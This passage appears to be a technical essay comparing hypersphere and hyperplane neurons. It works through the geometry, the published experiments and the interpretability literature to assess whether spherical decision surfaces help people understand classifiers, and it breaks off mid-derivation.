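# Whether curved decision surfaces make neural classifiers easier for people to interpret than hyperplanes

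## Planes, spheres and what it means to interpret a classifier

A neural classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. It passes each input, as a list of numbers, through a network of arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network labels most of a set of known examples correctly. The trained network may be very accurate, but its weights are a long list of numbers that mean little to most people, and interpretability researchers try to make sense of them.

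A standard neuron divides its inputs with a flat boundary. Some researchers build neurons that use a sphere instead, and argue that this makes the weights easier to read because a sphere has a centre and a size, which people understand. Judging this proposal requires some geometry and deciding what "easier to interpret" means.

### The standard neuron

The University of Leeds' teaching page *Linear classifier* introduces the arithmetic with a dataset that records the length and width of iris flowers' sepals and petals. If only petal length and petal width are used, each flower is a point on a plane. This plane is the input space, whose coordinates are the measurements given to the classifier. With all four measurements the input space has four dimensions, and for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels it has 784. The algebra is the same in these larger spaces, although they can't be drawn.

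A standard neuron computes

w·x + b

where x is the list of measurements, w holds one weight for each measurement, and b is one further number, the bias. The dot stands for the dot product: multiply matching entries and add the results. Suppose that w = (3, 4) and b = −12. The first flower in the Leeds table, an *Iris setosa*, has petals 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide, so the neuron computes 4.2 + 0.8 − 12 = −7. A flower with petals 4 cm long and 1.5 cm wide gives 12 + 6 − 12 = 6. If negative means *setosa* and positive means *Iris versicolor*, the neuron has classified both.

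The sum is zero along the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12. This line is the neuron's decision surface, the set of inputs at which it switches from one answer to the other. With three measurements instead of two, the decision surface would be a plane. A flat decision surface in any number of dimensions is called a hyperplane.

Duda, Hart and Stork's textbook chapter *Linear Discriminant Functions* shows that the weight vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points to its positive side. (Any two points on the surface give equal sums, so the dot product of w with the difference between them must be zero.) Changing the bias shifts the surface without turning it. Dividing the neuron's output by the length of w gives the distance from the input to the surface. Here w has length 5, so the *setosa* lies 1.4 cm from the line on the negative side and the other flower 1.2 cm from it on the positive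 side. Each weight is the amount the sum changes when its input increases by one unit, so one more centimetre of petal width raises the sum by 4.

Some sets of examples are linearly separable, meaning that one hyperplane can divide them without error. For the many that are not, the usual remedy is to combine neurons in layers. The neurons in a layer all receive the same inputs, and their outputs become the inputs of the next layer. The layers before the final one are called hidden layers. Between layers, the network normally applies a fixed non-linear rule, called the activation function, to each sum. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. Without an activation function, a stack of standard layers could do no more than a single layer.

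A hidden layer of 50 neurons turns each flower's measurements into 50 outputs. These are the coordinates of a point in a 50-dimensional space, called a latent space. A neuron in the next layer defines a hyperplane in this latent space, not in the input space of the original measurements. That hyperplane may correspond to a surface in the input space that is bent or broken into pieces.

### The hypersphere neuron

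When one class forms a compact cluster in the middle of another, it takes several flat surfaces to enclose the cluster. *The Hypersphere Neuron* (Banarer, Perwass and Sommer, 2003) proposed a neuron that can enclose it alone. The neuron's decision surface is a sphere, which consists of all the points at a distance r, the radius, from a centre c. In two dimensions this is a circle, and in more than three it is usually called a hypersphere.

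To find out whether a point x lies inside a sphere, one compares its squared distance from the centre, ||x − c||², with r². (The double bars denote the length of a vector.) Banarer and colleagues wanted to make this comparison with the same dot product that a standard neuron uses. Their device is the conformal embedding, which adds two coordinates to the input, a constant and the scaled squared length:

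X = (x, −1, −½||x||²)

The weights describe the sphere in a matching form:

S = (c, ½(||c||² − r²), 1)

Multiplying matching entries and adding gives

X·S = x·c − ½(||c||² − r²) − ½||x||²

Because ||x − c||² equals ||x||² − 2x·c + ||c||², this simplifies to

X·S = ½(r² − ||x − c||²)

The result is positive inside the sphere, zero on it and negative outside. For a circle with centre (2, 1) and radius 2, ||c||² is 5 and r² is 4, so S = (2, 1, 0.5, 1). Three points along a horizontal line show the change of sign.

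| Input x | Embedded input X | X·S | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, −1, −5) | 6 + 1 − 0.5 − 5 = 1.5 | inside |
| (4, 1) | (4, 1, −1, −8.5) | 8 + 1 − 0.5 − 8.5 = 0 | on the circle |
| (5, 1) | (5, 1, −1, −13) | 10 + 1 − 0.5 − 13 = −2.5 | outside |

The size of the output is harder to interpret than its sign. A standard neuron's output grows in proportion to the distance from its surface, but a hypersphere neuron's output involves squared distances. *Embed Me If You Can* (Melnyk, Felsberg and Wadenbäck, 2020) explains it with a right-angled triangle, one side of which is the tangent from the input point to the circle. From (5, 1) the tangent has length √5, and the output is minus half the square of that length, or −2.5. The output peaks at ½r² at the circle's centre and falls without limit as the point moves away outside the circle.

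During training the entries of S vary independently, so the last one need not end up as 1. Melnyk and colleagues call this last weight the scale factor and divide all the other weights by it to recover the centre and radius. Suppose training produces (−4, −2, −1, −2). Dividing by −2 gives (2, 1, 0.5, 1), the same circle as before. But the raw weights give −3 at (3, 1), inside the circle, and 5 at (5, 1), outside it, so the outside now counts as positive. The sign of the scale factor therefore determines which side of the circle is positive. *E(n)-Equivariant Spherical Decision Surfaces* (Melnyk, Felsberg and Daniilidis, 2026) still writes the neuron as X·S multiplied by a scale factor.

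Independent weights can also describe a sphere with a negative squared radius, which contains no points. For example, the weights (2, 1, 3, 1) give a centre of (2, 1) and a squared radius of −1, so the neuron's output is negative everywhere. Banarer and colleagues call this a hypersphere with an imaginary radius and accept it, saying that it may help training.

An activation function can follow the dot product, as in a standard neuron. Perwass, Banarer and Sommer point out in *Spherical Decision Surfaces Using Conformal Modelling* that if this function is S-shaped, the output depends only on the input's distance from the sphere's centre and is highest at the centre, or lowest there if the scale factor is negative. The neuron can then be read as measuring how near an input is to the centre.

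### Flat in one space, curved in another

X·S is an ordinary dot product, so the hypersphere neuron has a flat decision surface in the enlarged space of X. The sphere appears only in the original coordinates. For example, pushing every point on the sheet of petal measurements down by half its squared distance from the origin turns the sheet into an upside-down bowl. A slanted flat cut through the bowl looks like a circle from above.

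Duda, Hart and Stork show the same thing with a single measurement x. They replace x with the three numbers (1, x, x²), which bends the number line into a parabola. A plane with weights (−1, 1, 2) then gives −1 + x + 2x², which is positive when x is below −1 or above 0.5. The plane separates the middle of the line from both ends, which no single threshold on x could do. In one dimension, the points −1 and 0.5 form a "sphere" with centre −0.25 and radius 0.75.

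Added coordinates can produce other curves, but the number of weights grows quickly. The formula in *Linear Discriminant Functions* gives 1,326 weights for a neuron with 50 inputs that can use every squared term and every product of two inputs. A hypersphere neuron needs only 52, one more than a standard neuron with its bias. It needs fewer weights because it allows only one kind of curve, which is equally round in all directions.

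Conversely, a hyperplane is a sphere of infinite radius. If the last entry of S is zero, the squared length drops out of the sum, leaving w·x + b, and the surface has no centre. Banarer and colleagues therefore treat the standard neuron as a special case of theirs. In the petal example, the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12 has sphere weights (3, 4, 12, 0). Changing the final zero to 0.01 gives a circle with its centre at (300, 400) and a radius of about 497.6. The circle passes 2.41 cm from the origin and the line 2.40 cm, and the two are almost indistinguishable over the few centimetres that petals occupy.

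The centre of a spherical neuron can't always be read as a typical member of a class. When the last weight is close to zero, the centre can lie far outside the data, for example at an iris with petals three metres long. Its direction then gives the same information as a hyperplane's normal vector. Whether a neuron has learned a sphere with a meaningful centre can be checked in the trained weights.

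### What "easier to interpret" can mean

Melnyk and colleagues wrote in 2020 that spherical surfaces make a network's decisions "geometrically interpretable for humans". The phrase combines a claim about geometry with a claim about people, two things that the interpretability literature has long warned against merging. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas and that papers often claim it without defining it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which leaves open how to measure it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined. Three meanings matter for comparing spheres with hyperplanes.

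The most modest claim is that the parameters have a geometric meaning. Lipton calls a broader version of this decomposability, in which every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, distinguish formal properties of a model, which researchers can check analytically or by measurement, from claims about users, and note that formal properties require no user study. The algebraic derivation above is such a check, and the hypersphere neuron passes it whenever the squared radius is positive and the scale factor is not zero. The standard neuron also passes, because its weights give a direction and a distance as exactly as the hypersphere neuron's parameters give a centre and a radius. That a centre is more natural to read is a claim about users, not a formal property.

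Geometric meaning also depends on the axes. Lipton points out that decomposability fails if the inputs mean nothing to a person. A centre at (2, 1), for example, is informative only to someone who knows what those coordinates measure. Lipton adds that the weights of a linear model can be fragile. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has indicators of old age or infancy. Spheres have their own weakness because their shape depends on the units. Converting petal width to millimetres while leaving petal length in centimetres turns the circle into an ellipse, but a straight line stays straight.

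A stronger sense of interpretability requires an explanation to be faithful, which means it matches what the classifier computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast this with plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. For a single hypersphere neuron, a drawing of the sphere is fully faithful because the sphere is the whole rule. In a network of many neurons, a drawing of one neuron's sphere may explain little about the network's final answer.

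Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires intervening on the input or the model and observing the result. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for explanations that score the relevance of parts of an input. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input or the model's internal state, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of alteration. For a picture of a spherical decision surface, the equivalent test would be to move inputs across the drawn surface and record whether the classifier's answer changes where the picture shows the boundary.

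Asking people whether the picture looks right does not test whether it reflects how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could judge this, they would not need the explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust and do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to test models described as "inherently interpretable" like any others, and this applies to networks of spheres. They do not require perfect faithfulness and prefer to measure it by degree.

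In the most demanding sense, a classifier is interpretable if its explanation helps people predict or correct it. *XALIGN* (2026) argues that faithfulness and stability are necessary but do not guarantee that an explanation is useful to people. For example, the formula for a sphere in 784 dimensions is exact, but nobody can keep all 784 coordinates of its centre in mind.

Only experiments with people can settle this kind of claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two suitable tasks. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what would have to change to produce a different one. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's view, the most direct evidence comes from testing people on the real job, for instance by counting how many of the model's errors doctors catch when making diagnoses.

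From here on, simulatability means how well a person can predict a classifier's output from its explanation. (Lipton uses the word more strictly, for a model so simple that a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time.) Predictions should be scored by whether they match the model's output, even when the model is wrong. In its study of bird classifiers, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counted a response as successful when the participant chose the same class as the model, whether or not it was correct. If responses were scored against the correct class instead, a participant who simply knows birds would seem to understand the model.

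Prior knowledge can still inflate the score. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human participants. The models received a task description and the class names, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. They still matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so always giving the true label would have scored 50%. Adding explanations changed the models' predictions only slightly. A fair comparison of spheres and hyperplanes therefore needs human participants, a control group that sees no explanation, and enough test items that the classifier gets wrong to show who has understood it.

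## The case for spheres: neurons whose weights give centres and radii

Banarer, Perwass and Sommer, computer scientists at the University of Kiel, invented the hypersphere neuron and published three papers about it in 2003. They argued that a few spheres could replace many planes, but they did not set out to make networks easier to interpret. In 2020, a group at Linköping University in Sweden added the claim that spheres help people understand a network's decisions. The group has continued to develop spherical neurons, but in its later papers it gives a different reason for using them.

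### Fewer neurons for the same task

A large enough network of standard neurons can approximate any arrangement of classes, but as Perwass and colleagues point out, this guarantee doesn't specify how many neurons the network will need. Neurons with more complicated decision surfaces may reduce that number, but this doesn't help if each neuron takes too long to compute. Spheres only require the additional calculation of the input's squared length. All the neurons in a layer can share the result, so the extra computation is roughly that of one more neuron per layer.

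According to Banarer and colleagues, a single sphere can separate two classes if and only if some point c is closer to every example of one class than to any example of the other. This holds for any number of input measurements, because only the distance from c matters. In two illustrations with compact clusters of one class inside another, they used two and three sphere neurons in the first layer. They say that a standard network would need at least four.

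Spheres also add a little capacity. The usual measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of points that a neuron can divide in every possible way. It is one higher for a sphere neuron than for a standard neuron with the same number of inputs. Banarer and colleagues give this difference for one input, where the values are three and two, but say that the two kinds are equal when there are more inputs. The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.8) are a counterexample. No straight line separates the first and last from the other two, but a circle with centre (0.4, 0.4) and radius 0.6 does, and the sign of the scale factor can make either side positive. Straight lines can produce all the other divisions, so a sphere neuron can divide these four points in every possible way. A standard neuron with two inputs can't do this for any set of four points. The difference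 is also one in higher dimensions, since a sphere neuron is a standard neuron with one extra input.

The Kiel group also suggested using the squared length to mark some training examples as more reliable than others. Adding q² to the squared length of a reliable example, where q is the confidence in it, makes the neuron compute ½(r² − ||x − c||² − q²). The example then appears further from the centre than it is, so training moves the sphere until the example lies well inside it.

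Perwass and colleagues tested the economy argument on the iris data, which cover 150 flowers from three species. They trained single-layer networks on 39 flowers and tested them on the other 111. In one version each network had three neurons, one per species. In the other it had two, and each species was coded as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). They also tried radial basis function networks, whose hidden neurons respond most strongly at a centre and more weakly with distance from it.

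| Network | Test errors with three neurons | Test errors with two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere neurons | 7 | 7 |
| Standard neurons | 2 | 31 |
| Radial basis neurons | 11 | 20 |

Two spheres classified the data nearly as well as three planes, making five more errors. The radial basis network needed at least ten hidden neurons to reach similar results.

Perwass and colleagues conclude that two hyperplanes cannot separate the three species. But the standard network's 31 errors may be largely due to the choice of codes, and they do not report which species had which code. Each neuron has to accept two species and reject the third. *Iris versicolor* lies between the other two species in petal size. If a neuron has to reject *versicolor* and accept the other two, a sphere whose inside is negative will work, but a plane will not. If *versicolor* has the code (1, 1) instead, two planes, each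 cutting off one of the other species, come close to separating all three.

The saving was larger on the two-spirals test, a standard problem where two classes of points lie on spirals that coil three times around each other. A network with 10 hidden sphere neurons classified every point correctly. A standard network with 60 hidden neurons reached 97%, and a radial basis network needed 80 to classify every point. *Design of a Multilayered Feed-Forward Neural Network Using Hypersphere Neurons*, by Banarer, Perwass and Sommer, compares smaller networks on the same problem, averaging over 100 trials for each size from 2 to 10 hidden neurons. Five sphere neurons did better than seven standard ones, with the same number of weights by the paper's count. The five-neuron networks used a simplified training method that treats the squared length as if it were unrelated to the other inputs, which made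 training faster and its results more stable.

In a third test, Perwass and colleagues photographed a screw, a bridge and a triangle from above, taking 360 pictures of each and turning the object one degree between pictures. They reduced each 35-by-35-pixel picture to three numbers, the strengths of the three image patterns that account for most of the variation among the bridge pictures. Two hidden sphere neurons were enough to tell the objects apart, while a standard network needed three hidden neurons and a radial basis network needed eight.

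Their paper includes a drawing of these two spheres among the data points to explain why two neurons are enough, since each object's pictures form a compact group. The drawing makes no point about interpretability, but it shows exactly what two learned neurons compute. The researchers could draw it only because they had first compressed 1,225 pixel values into three. The centre of each sphere therefore gives the strengths of three abstract image patterns, which mean much less to a person than a length or a width.

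### One sphere for each point

Melnyk and colleagues argue in *Embed Me If You Can* that spheres "improve the understanding of the decision-making process", as long as the embedding respects the geometry of the input. They start from the link between spheres and distance. Someone who knows how far the third corner of a triangle is from the other two can find it by drawing a circle around each and seeing where the circles cross.

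Their proviso concerns inputs that consist of several points, such as a laser scan of an object. If an object has four points with three coordinates each, the multilayer network from Kiel would treat these as one list of 12 numbers. Its first-layer neurons would then be spheres in a 12-dimensional space, which nobody can picture. Melnyk and colleagues also object that such a sphere has the wrong symmetries. A sphere stays the same under any rotation about its centre, but most rotations of a 12-dimensional space don't correspond to any movement of a solid object. For example, a rotation might replace the height of the first point with the width of the third.

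They therefore embed each point separately. Each point xᵢ becomes a list Xᵢ of five numbers, so four points give 20 numbers, and a first-layer neuron has 20 weights. Let Wᵢ stand for the five weights that multiply Xᵢ. The neuron's output is the sum of four dot products:

z = X₁·W₁ + X₂·W₂ + X₃·W₃ + X₄·W₄

Each block of five weights describes a sphere in ordinary three-dimensional space. Dividing the block by its scale factor, γᵢ, gives Sᵢ, with a centre cᵢ and a radius rᵢ. For any number of points the output is then

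z = Σ γᵢ Xᵢ·Sᵢ = ½ Σ γᵢ (rᵢ² − ||xᵢ − cᵢ||²)

where Σ means that one adds up the terms for all the points. Melnyk and colleagues call this unit a geometric neuron. When the input is a single point, it is the same as a hypersphere neuron.

For example, a neuron might take two points in the plane. Its first circle has centre (0, 0), radius 1 and scale factor 1, so the inside is positive. Its second has centre (3, 0), radius 1 and scale factor −2, so the outside is positive.

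| First point | Second point | First term | Second term | Output z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (3, 2) | 0.375 | 3 | 3.375 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 2) | −1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 2) | −4 | 3 | −1 |

Between the first row and the second, the first point leaves its circle, but the neuron's output stays positive because the second term outweighs the first. The output changes sign only when the first point has moved further away. A geometric neuron's output depends on a weighted sum, so a point can cross its sphere without changing the sign of the output. To predict what the neuron will do from a drawing of the spheres, a person also needs the scale factors.

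If all the scale factors are equal, the sum describes a single sphere in the space of all the coordinates, and its centre is the separate centres joined end to end. One can therefore also read the earlier network's 12-dimensional sphere in three dimensions, by splitting its centre into four points. The geometric neuron adds a separate scale factor for each point, so it can give some points more weight than others or swap the inside and outside of individual spheres. It also has a separate radius for each point, although only a weighted sum of the squared radii affects the output.

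Melnyk and colleagues assume that an object's points always arrive in the same order, so each sphere tests the same corner every time. Only the first layer embeds each point separately. The next layer embeds the first layer's outputs as one vector, so its spheres lie in a latent space.

### The Tetris experiment

Melnyk and colleagues tested the geometric neuron on eight shapes from a three-dimensional version of the game Tetris. Each shape consists of four points, and the eight include a square, a line, a corner and two shapes that mirror each other. For every example, the researchers turned a shape by a random angle about a random axis and shifted it by up to three units in each direction. They trained networks to identify the shape, using 1,000 examples for training, 9,000 for validation and 90,000 for testing. They trained each network 50 times on fresh training data.

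The three networks were tiny and nearly equal in size. The standard network had 6 hidden neurons and 134 parameters, and the earlier sphere network had 5 hidden neurons and 126 parameters. The new network had 128 parameters and 4 geometric neurons, each with four spheres, for a total of 16 spheres in its hidden layer. The standard network used the activation function that worked best for it, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The two sphere networks did much better without an activation function, since the squared lengths already make them non-linear.

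The researchers made the task harder in two separate variations. In one, they added noise by randomly moving each coordinate by up to 0.1 or 0.2 units, where neighbouring points in a shape are one unit apart. In the other, the rotation split, they trained the networks on shapes rotated by 0 to 45 and 180 to 225 degrees and tested them on different angles. The table gives the average accuracy over all 50 runs and, in brackets, the average for the ten runs that did best in validation.

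| Test | Standard network | Earlier sphere network | Geometric neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All angles, no noise | 71.7% (78.0%) | 92.5% (92.8%) | 91.8% (92.5%) |
| All angles, noise 0.1 | 65.3% (71.7%) | 81.3% (86.9%) | 81.8% (89.3%) |
| All angles, noise 0.2 | 60.7% (65.9%) | 68.2% (72.2%) | 69.7% (79.6%) |
| Rotation split, no noise | 55.3% (63.8%) | 87.6% (88.3%) | 87.9% (89.0%) |
| Rotation split, noise 0.1 | 51.8% (56.5%) | 78.4% (83.8%) | 80.3% (87.5%) |
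| Rotation split, noise 0.2 | 48.4% (53.3%) | 65.7% (70.4%) | 68.2% (79.4%) |

Both sphere networks did much better than the standard one, especially on angles absent from the training data. At this size, therefore, curved surfaces suit the task much better than flat ones. But the researchers estimate that the geometric network needs 1.6 to 2 times as much computation as a standard one.

The two sphere networks differ much less from each other. On clean data, the earlier network, with 12-dimensional spheres, did as well as the one whose spheres a person can draw, so the accuracy gained from spheres doesn't depend on people being able to picture them. With noise, the geometric neurons led by 0.5 to 2.5 points over all 50 runs, but the standard deviation of their accuracy across runs was 5 to 8 points. The lead was clearer among the ten best runs, where it reached 9 points in the hardest test.

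### Moving the spheres along with the shapes

Rotating and shifting a shape together with the spheres around it doesn't change the distances between the shape's points and the spheres' centres. A geometric neuron uses only distances, so its output stays the same too. A rotation R followed by a shift t takes a point x to Rx + t and a centre c to Rc + t. The distance between the new positions is ||R(x − c)||, which equals ||x − c|| because rotations preserve length.

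Melnyk and colleagues worked out how this movement changes a sphere's five weights. The centre c becomes Rc + t, the fourth weight grows by t·Rc + ½||t||², and the last stays at 1. Because the rule is linear, it also works on the raw weights, before division by the scale factor. To check the rule, they applied 10,000 random movements to the test shapes, to a trained network's spheres, or to both.

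| Network | Original shapes | Moved shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Original spheres | 91.98% | 86.09% |
| Moved spheres | 86.11% | 91.98% |

Accuracy did not change when the shapes and spheres moved together, but it fell to about 86% when only one of them moved. The learned weights thus behave like objects in the same space as the shapes, which supports the claim that the parameters have a geometric meaning. Someone using the network in a differently oriented room can rotate its spheres instead of retraining it.

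The isometry test gives no reason to prefer spheres to planes, because all three networks would pass it. Melnyk and colleagues say that neither the earlier sphere network nor a standard one would, because three-dimensional movements do not apply to surfaces in 12 dimensions. But a standard neuron that receives four points computes w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + w₃·x₃ + w₄·x₄ + b, where each wᵢ is a direction in three-dimensional space. If the shape is rotated by R and shifted by t, one can keep the output unchanged by rotating every wᵢ by R and subtracting t·(Rw₁ + Rw₂ + Rw₃ + Rw₄) from the bias. The same is true of the earlier sphere network if one splits its 12-dimensional centre into four points and moves each of them with the shape.

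### Drawings of spheres around Tetris points

Melnyk and colleagues drew some of their network's spheres to show that it is easier to explain. One drawing shows the four spheres of a single hidden neuron together with the points of two Tetris shapes. Blue spheres are positive inside, and red ones, which have a negative scale factor, are positive outside, with arrows marking the direction. A second drawing shows one of the spheres alone. A point of the corner shape lies inside it and gives a value of about 39 before the scale factor is applied, while the matching point of the square lies outside and gives about −51. A viewer can see at once that this sphere helps to tell these two examples apart.

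The sphere is also much larger than the shapes. Inside it, the value is ½(r² − d²), where d is the distance from the centre, so a value of 39.15 requires a radius r of at least 8.8 units. The longest Tetris shape measures 3 units, and the researchers had to add a close-up to make the shapes visible beside the spheres. The sphere's surface divides the whole region in which the shapes may appear, as a plane would but with a gentle curve, rather than fitting snugly around a corner of a shape.

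These drawings are the paper's only evidence about human understanding. Melnyk and colleagues did not ask anyone to use them to predict the network's answers, or to say how a shape would have to change to get a different answer. They also did not draw the standard network for comparison, although its weights also split into one direction for each point, which they could have drawn as an arrow or a plane. The drawings cover only one of the four hidden neurons. To work out which shape the network would name, a viewer would also need the other three neurons and the output layer, whose eight spheres lie in a four-dimensional latent space.

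### From understanding to symmetry

The Linköping group's later work uses spheres differently, to handle rotated inputs. A chair is still a chair when it lies on its side, and a classifier with this built in does not need training examples of chairs at every angle. A function is invariant to rotation if rotating the input leaves the output unchanged, and equivariant if rotating the input changes the output in a matching, predictable way. Engineers often build networks from equivariant layers, which preserve information about orientation, and make only the final output invariant.

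*Steerable 3D Spherical Neurons* (Melnyk, Felsberg and Wadenbäck, 2021) makes spherical neurons equivariant to rotation. The squared distance between an input x and a centre c is ||x||² + ||c||² − 2x·c. Rotating the input about the origin changes only the last term, so the neuron's output follows a cosine curve around a constant level as the input turns. In three dimensions, three numbers describe the changing part and a fourth describes the constant. The outputs of four copies of the sphere, with their centres at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, are therefore enough to calculate what a rotated version of the neuron would output.

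They checked this on the Tetris shapes and on recordings of people performing ten actions, with the positions of 20 joints in each frame. A network trained on upright skeletons recognised the action in 92.9% of test frames. The researchers then fixed its weights, replaced each first-layer sphere with four copies and rotated the skeletons at random 1,000 times. The accuracy was still 92.9%, but the method needed the rotation as an input, and they left finding it to future work. They credit their result to a "complete understanding of the geometry of the spherical neurons". They mean the mathematical understanding used to prove a theorem about the neurons, and the paper does not try to explain a trained network's decisions to a user.

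*TetraSphere* (Melnyk, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical system. It passes scanned objects through a layer of steerable spheres and then through an existing equivariant network. That network has about 2.9 million parameters, and each steerable neuron adds five. Melnyk and colleagues trained the system on objects rotated only about the vertical axis and tested it on objects rotated in any direction. On the hardest set of real scans, its accuracy was between 78.5% and 79.2%, depending on the number of steerable neurons, compared with 77.9% for the existing network alone. The accuracy of a comparable network with no built-in symmetry fell from 78.1% to 16.1% when the objects could rotate freely.

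Reading the weights did reveal something unexpected in TetraSphere. The system can choose a different steerable neuron for each object, but it always chose the same one, because training had pushed all but one of the learned scale factors close to zero. This made the outputs of the other neurons negligible, so engineers can delete them after training. The finding is useful, but it came from the scale factors rather than the centres or radii, and it showed only which parts of the network were idle. One sphere and its three copies at the front of a network with millions of parameters reveal little about how the network recognises a chair.

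*On Learning Deep O(n)-Equivariant Hyperspheres* (Melnyk, Felsberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the construction to any number of dimensions. In n dimensions it takes n + 1 copies of a sphere, arranged like the corners of the n-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. Each layer turns n numbers into n + 1, so the next layer works with spheres in a space of one more dimension. The paper justifies using spheres on the grounds that no other shape in ordinary space has more symmetries, and gives molecules and proteins as applications. It reports accuracy and speed on the skeleton recordings and on two problems with five-dimensional points, one of which is estimating the volume that 16 points enclose. The network beat other equivariant methods in most comparisons, although a plain network did slightly better on the volume problem when there were few training examples. The paper does not claim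 that people can interpret the result. Embedding each five-dimensional point separately respects the geometry of the input, as *Embed Me If You Can* requires, but people cannot picture the resulting spheres.

The public account of the research has changed in the same way. WASP, the Swedish research programme in which Melnyk took his doctorate, published a profile of him in 2025. *Clearing danger, shaping decisions* presents spherical neurons as a way to capture richer patterns with fewer neurons and to build symmetry into a model. It also mentions robustness and reduced computation, but not explanations for people. In 2003, the Kiel group had also promised fewer neurons.

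Earlier equivariant spheres handled rotations and reflections but not shifts, so engineers usually had to move each object's centre to the origin first. *E(n)-Equivariant Spherical Decision Surfaces* (Melnyk and colleagues, 2026) removes this step by handling shifts too. (E(n) means all rotations, reflections and shifts in n dimensions.) Melnyk and colleagues first show that the outputs of the n + 1 copies contain the original point x and one further number that depends on the length of x. A shift adds a constant to x, which matrix multiplication alone cannot do, so they append one fixed number to the output. This number makes shifts possible in the same way that a bias lets a standard neuron move its plane away from the origin.

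Melnyk and colleagues tested the construction on seven Tetris shapes, leaving out one of the mirror pair because their method treats reflections as the same shape. The training set contained each shape once, and the test set had 7,000 rotated, reflected and shifted versions. A network with ten spherical neurons and 127 parameters classified all of them correctly. A standard network with 191 parameters scored 14.7%, about what guessing would give. Training it on randomly moved copies raised this to 15.9%, and centring the shapes as well raised it to 36.5%. They call their neuron a "geometric primitive" and not a layer that others can drop into a network, because its output does not have the form that another such neuron needs as input. They say their work improves the understanding of what equivariant spheres learn, but they mean the algebraic split of the output into its parts.

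The perfect score comes at the expense of the kind of reading that the 2021 conference version of *Embed Me If You Can* offered. For each pair of points and each neuron, the network computes

α(2r² − 2||c||² − ||xᵢ − xⱼ||²)

where α is √n/(2||c||). The centre c appears only through its length, so a sphere on the left of the origin gives the same result as one equally far to the right. A classifier that must ignore where a shape is can't make use of whether one of its corners lies near a particular place. What the network measures is the distance between two points of the shape, and the learned centre and radius only set the scale and the starting level of that measurement.

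## The case for comparison with a typical example

A network can learn a sphere whose centre resembles nothing in the data. Researchers who work with prototypes want the centre to be an example that people can look at, so that they can explain a decision by saying that the input is close enough to that example. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, point out that experts already explain their decisions this way. Radiologists compare a suspected tumour with images of typical tumours, and an ornithologist may recognise a sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical member of the species.

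A ball, meaning a sphere together with its inside, expresses this explanation exactly. Its centre is the example and its radius is the difference one tolerates, whereas a hyperplane has a direction and a position but no example. For example, the centre could be the *Iris setosa* with petals 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide, and the radius 1 cm. A flower with petals 1.9 cm by 0.4 cm is then 0.54 cm away and counts as *setosa*, while one with petals 4 cm by 1.5 cm is 2.9 cm away and doesn't.

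People also compare something with two examples and choose the closer one, and this rule produces a hyperplane. If a and b are the examples, the boundary lies where ||x − a||² = ||x − b||². The ||x||² terms cancel, which leaves a flat surface halfway between a and b. For the *setosa* above and the 4 cm flower, it is the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 6.25. Comparison with examples therefore favours spheres for judging whether an input is close enough to one example, but not for judging which of two examples is closer.

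### Radial basis function networks

Radial basis function networks, which researchers at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment introduced in 1988, build this comparison into their hidden layer. The usual formula for the network's output is

Σ aᵢ exp(−βᵢ||x − cᵢ||²)

where cᵢ is the centre of neuron i, βᵢ sets how quickly its response fades with distance, and aᵢ is its weight in the output. Engineers often choose the centres first, either by picking training examples at random or by averaging clusters of them, and then fit the output weights. If they pick training examples, every hidden neuron is a stored case that one can look up.

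These neurons are close relatives of the hypersphere neuron. If γ is a positive scale factor, applying the exponential function to a hypersphere neuron's output gives

exp(γX·S) = exp(½γr²) · exp(−½γ||x − c||²)

The first factor is a constant that the output weight can absorb, and the second is a radial basis neuron with β = ½γ. A radial basis neuron therefore has a centre and a width but no radius, so it has no boundary of its own. A boundary appears only when the output layer adds the responses together, and it generally isn't a sphere.

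A hypersphere neuron's raw output falls without limit as inputs get farther from the centre, so a distant input can dominate the next layer. A radial basis neuron's response instead fades to zero, and moving its centre hardly changes its response to distant inputs. A person can therefore explain one decision by looking at the few nearest centres and ignoring the rest. But covering a large region takes many radial basis neurons, as in the two-spirals test.

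### Finding a short explanation

Eiben, Ganian and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Concise Hypersphere Classification*, call spheres and hyperplanes the "two arguably simplest" kinds of classifier to explain. They give this as a reason to study spheres but do not test it. They study how hard it is for a computer to find a sphere that contains every example from one set and none from another.

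For ordinary numerical measurements the problem is easy. By Banarer and colleagues' rule for separable classes, the centre c must satisfy ||b − c||² < ||r − c||² for any blue example b and red example r. Again the squared term cancels, leaving a linear condition on c:

2(r − b)·c < ||r||² − ||b||²

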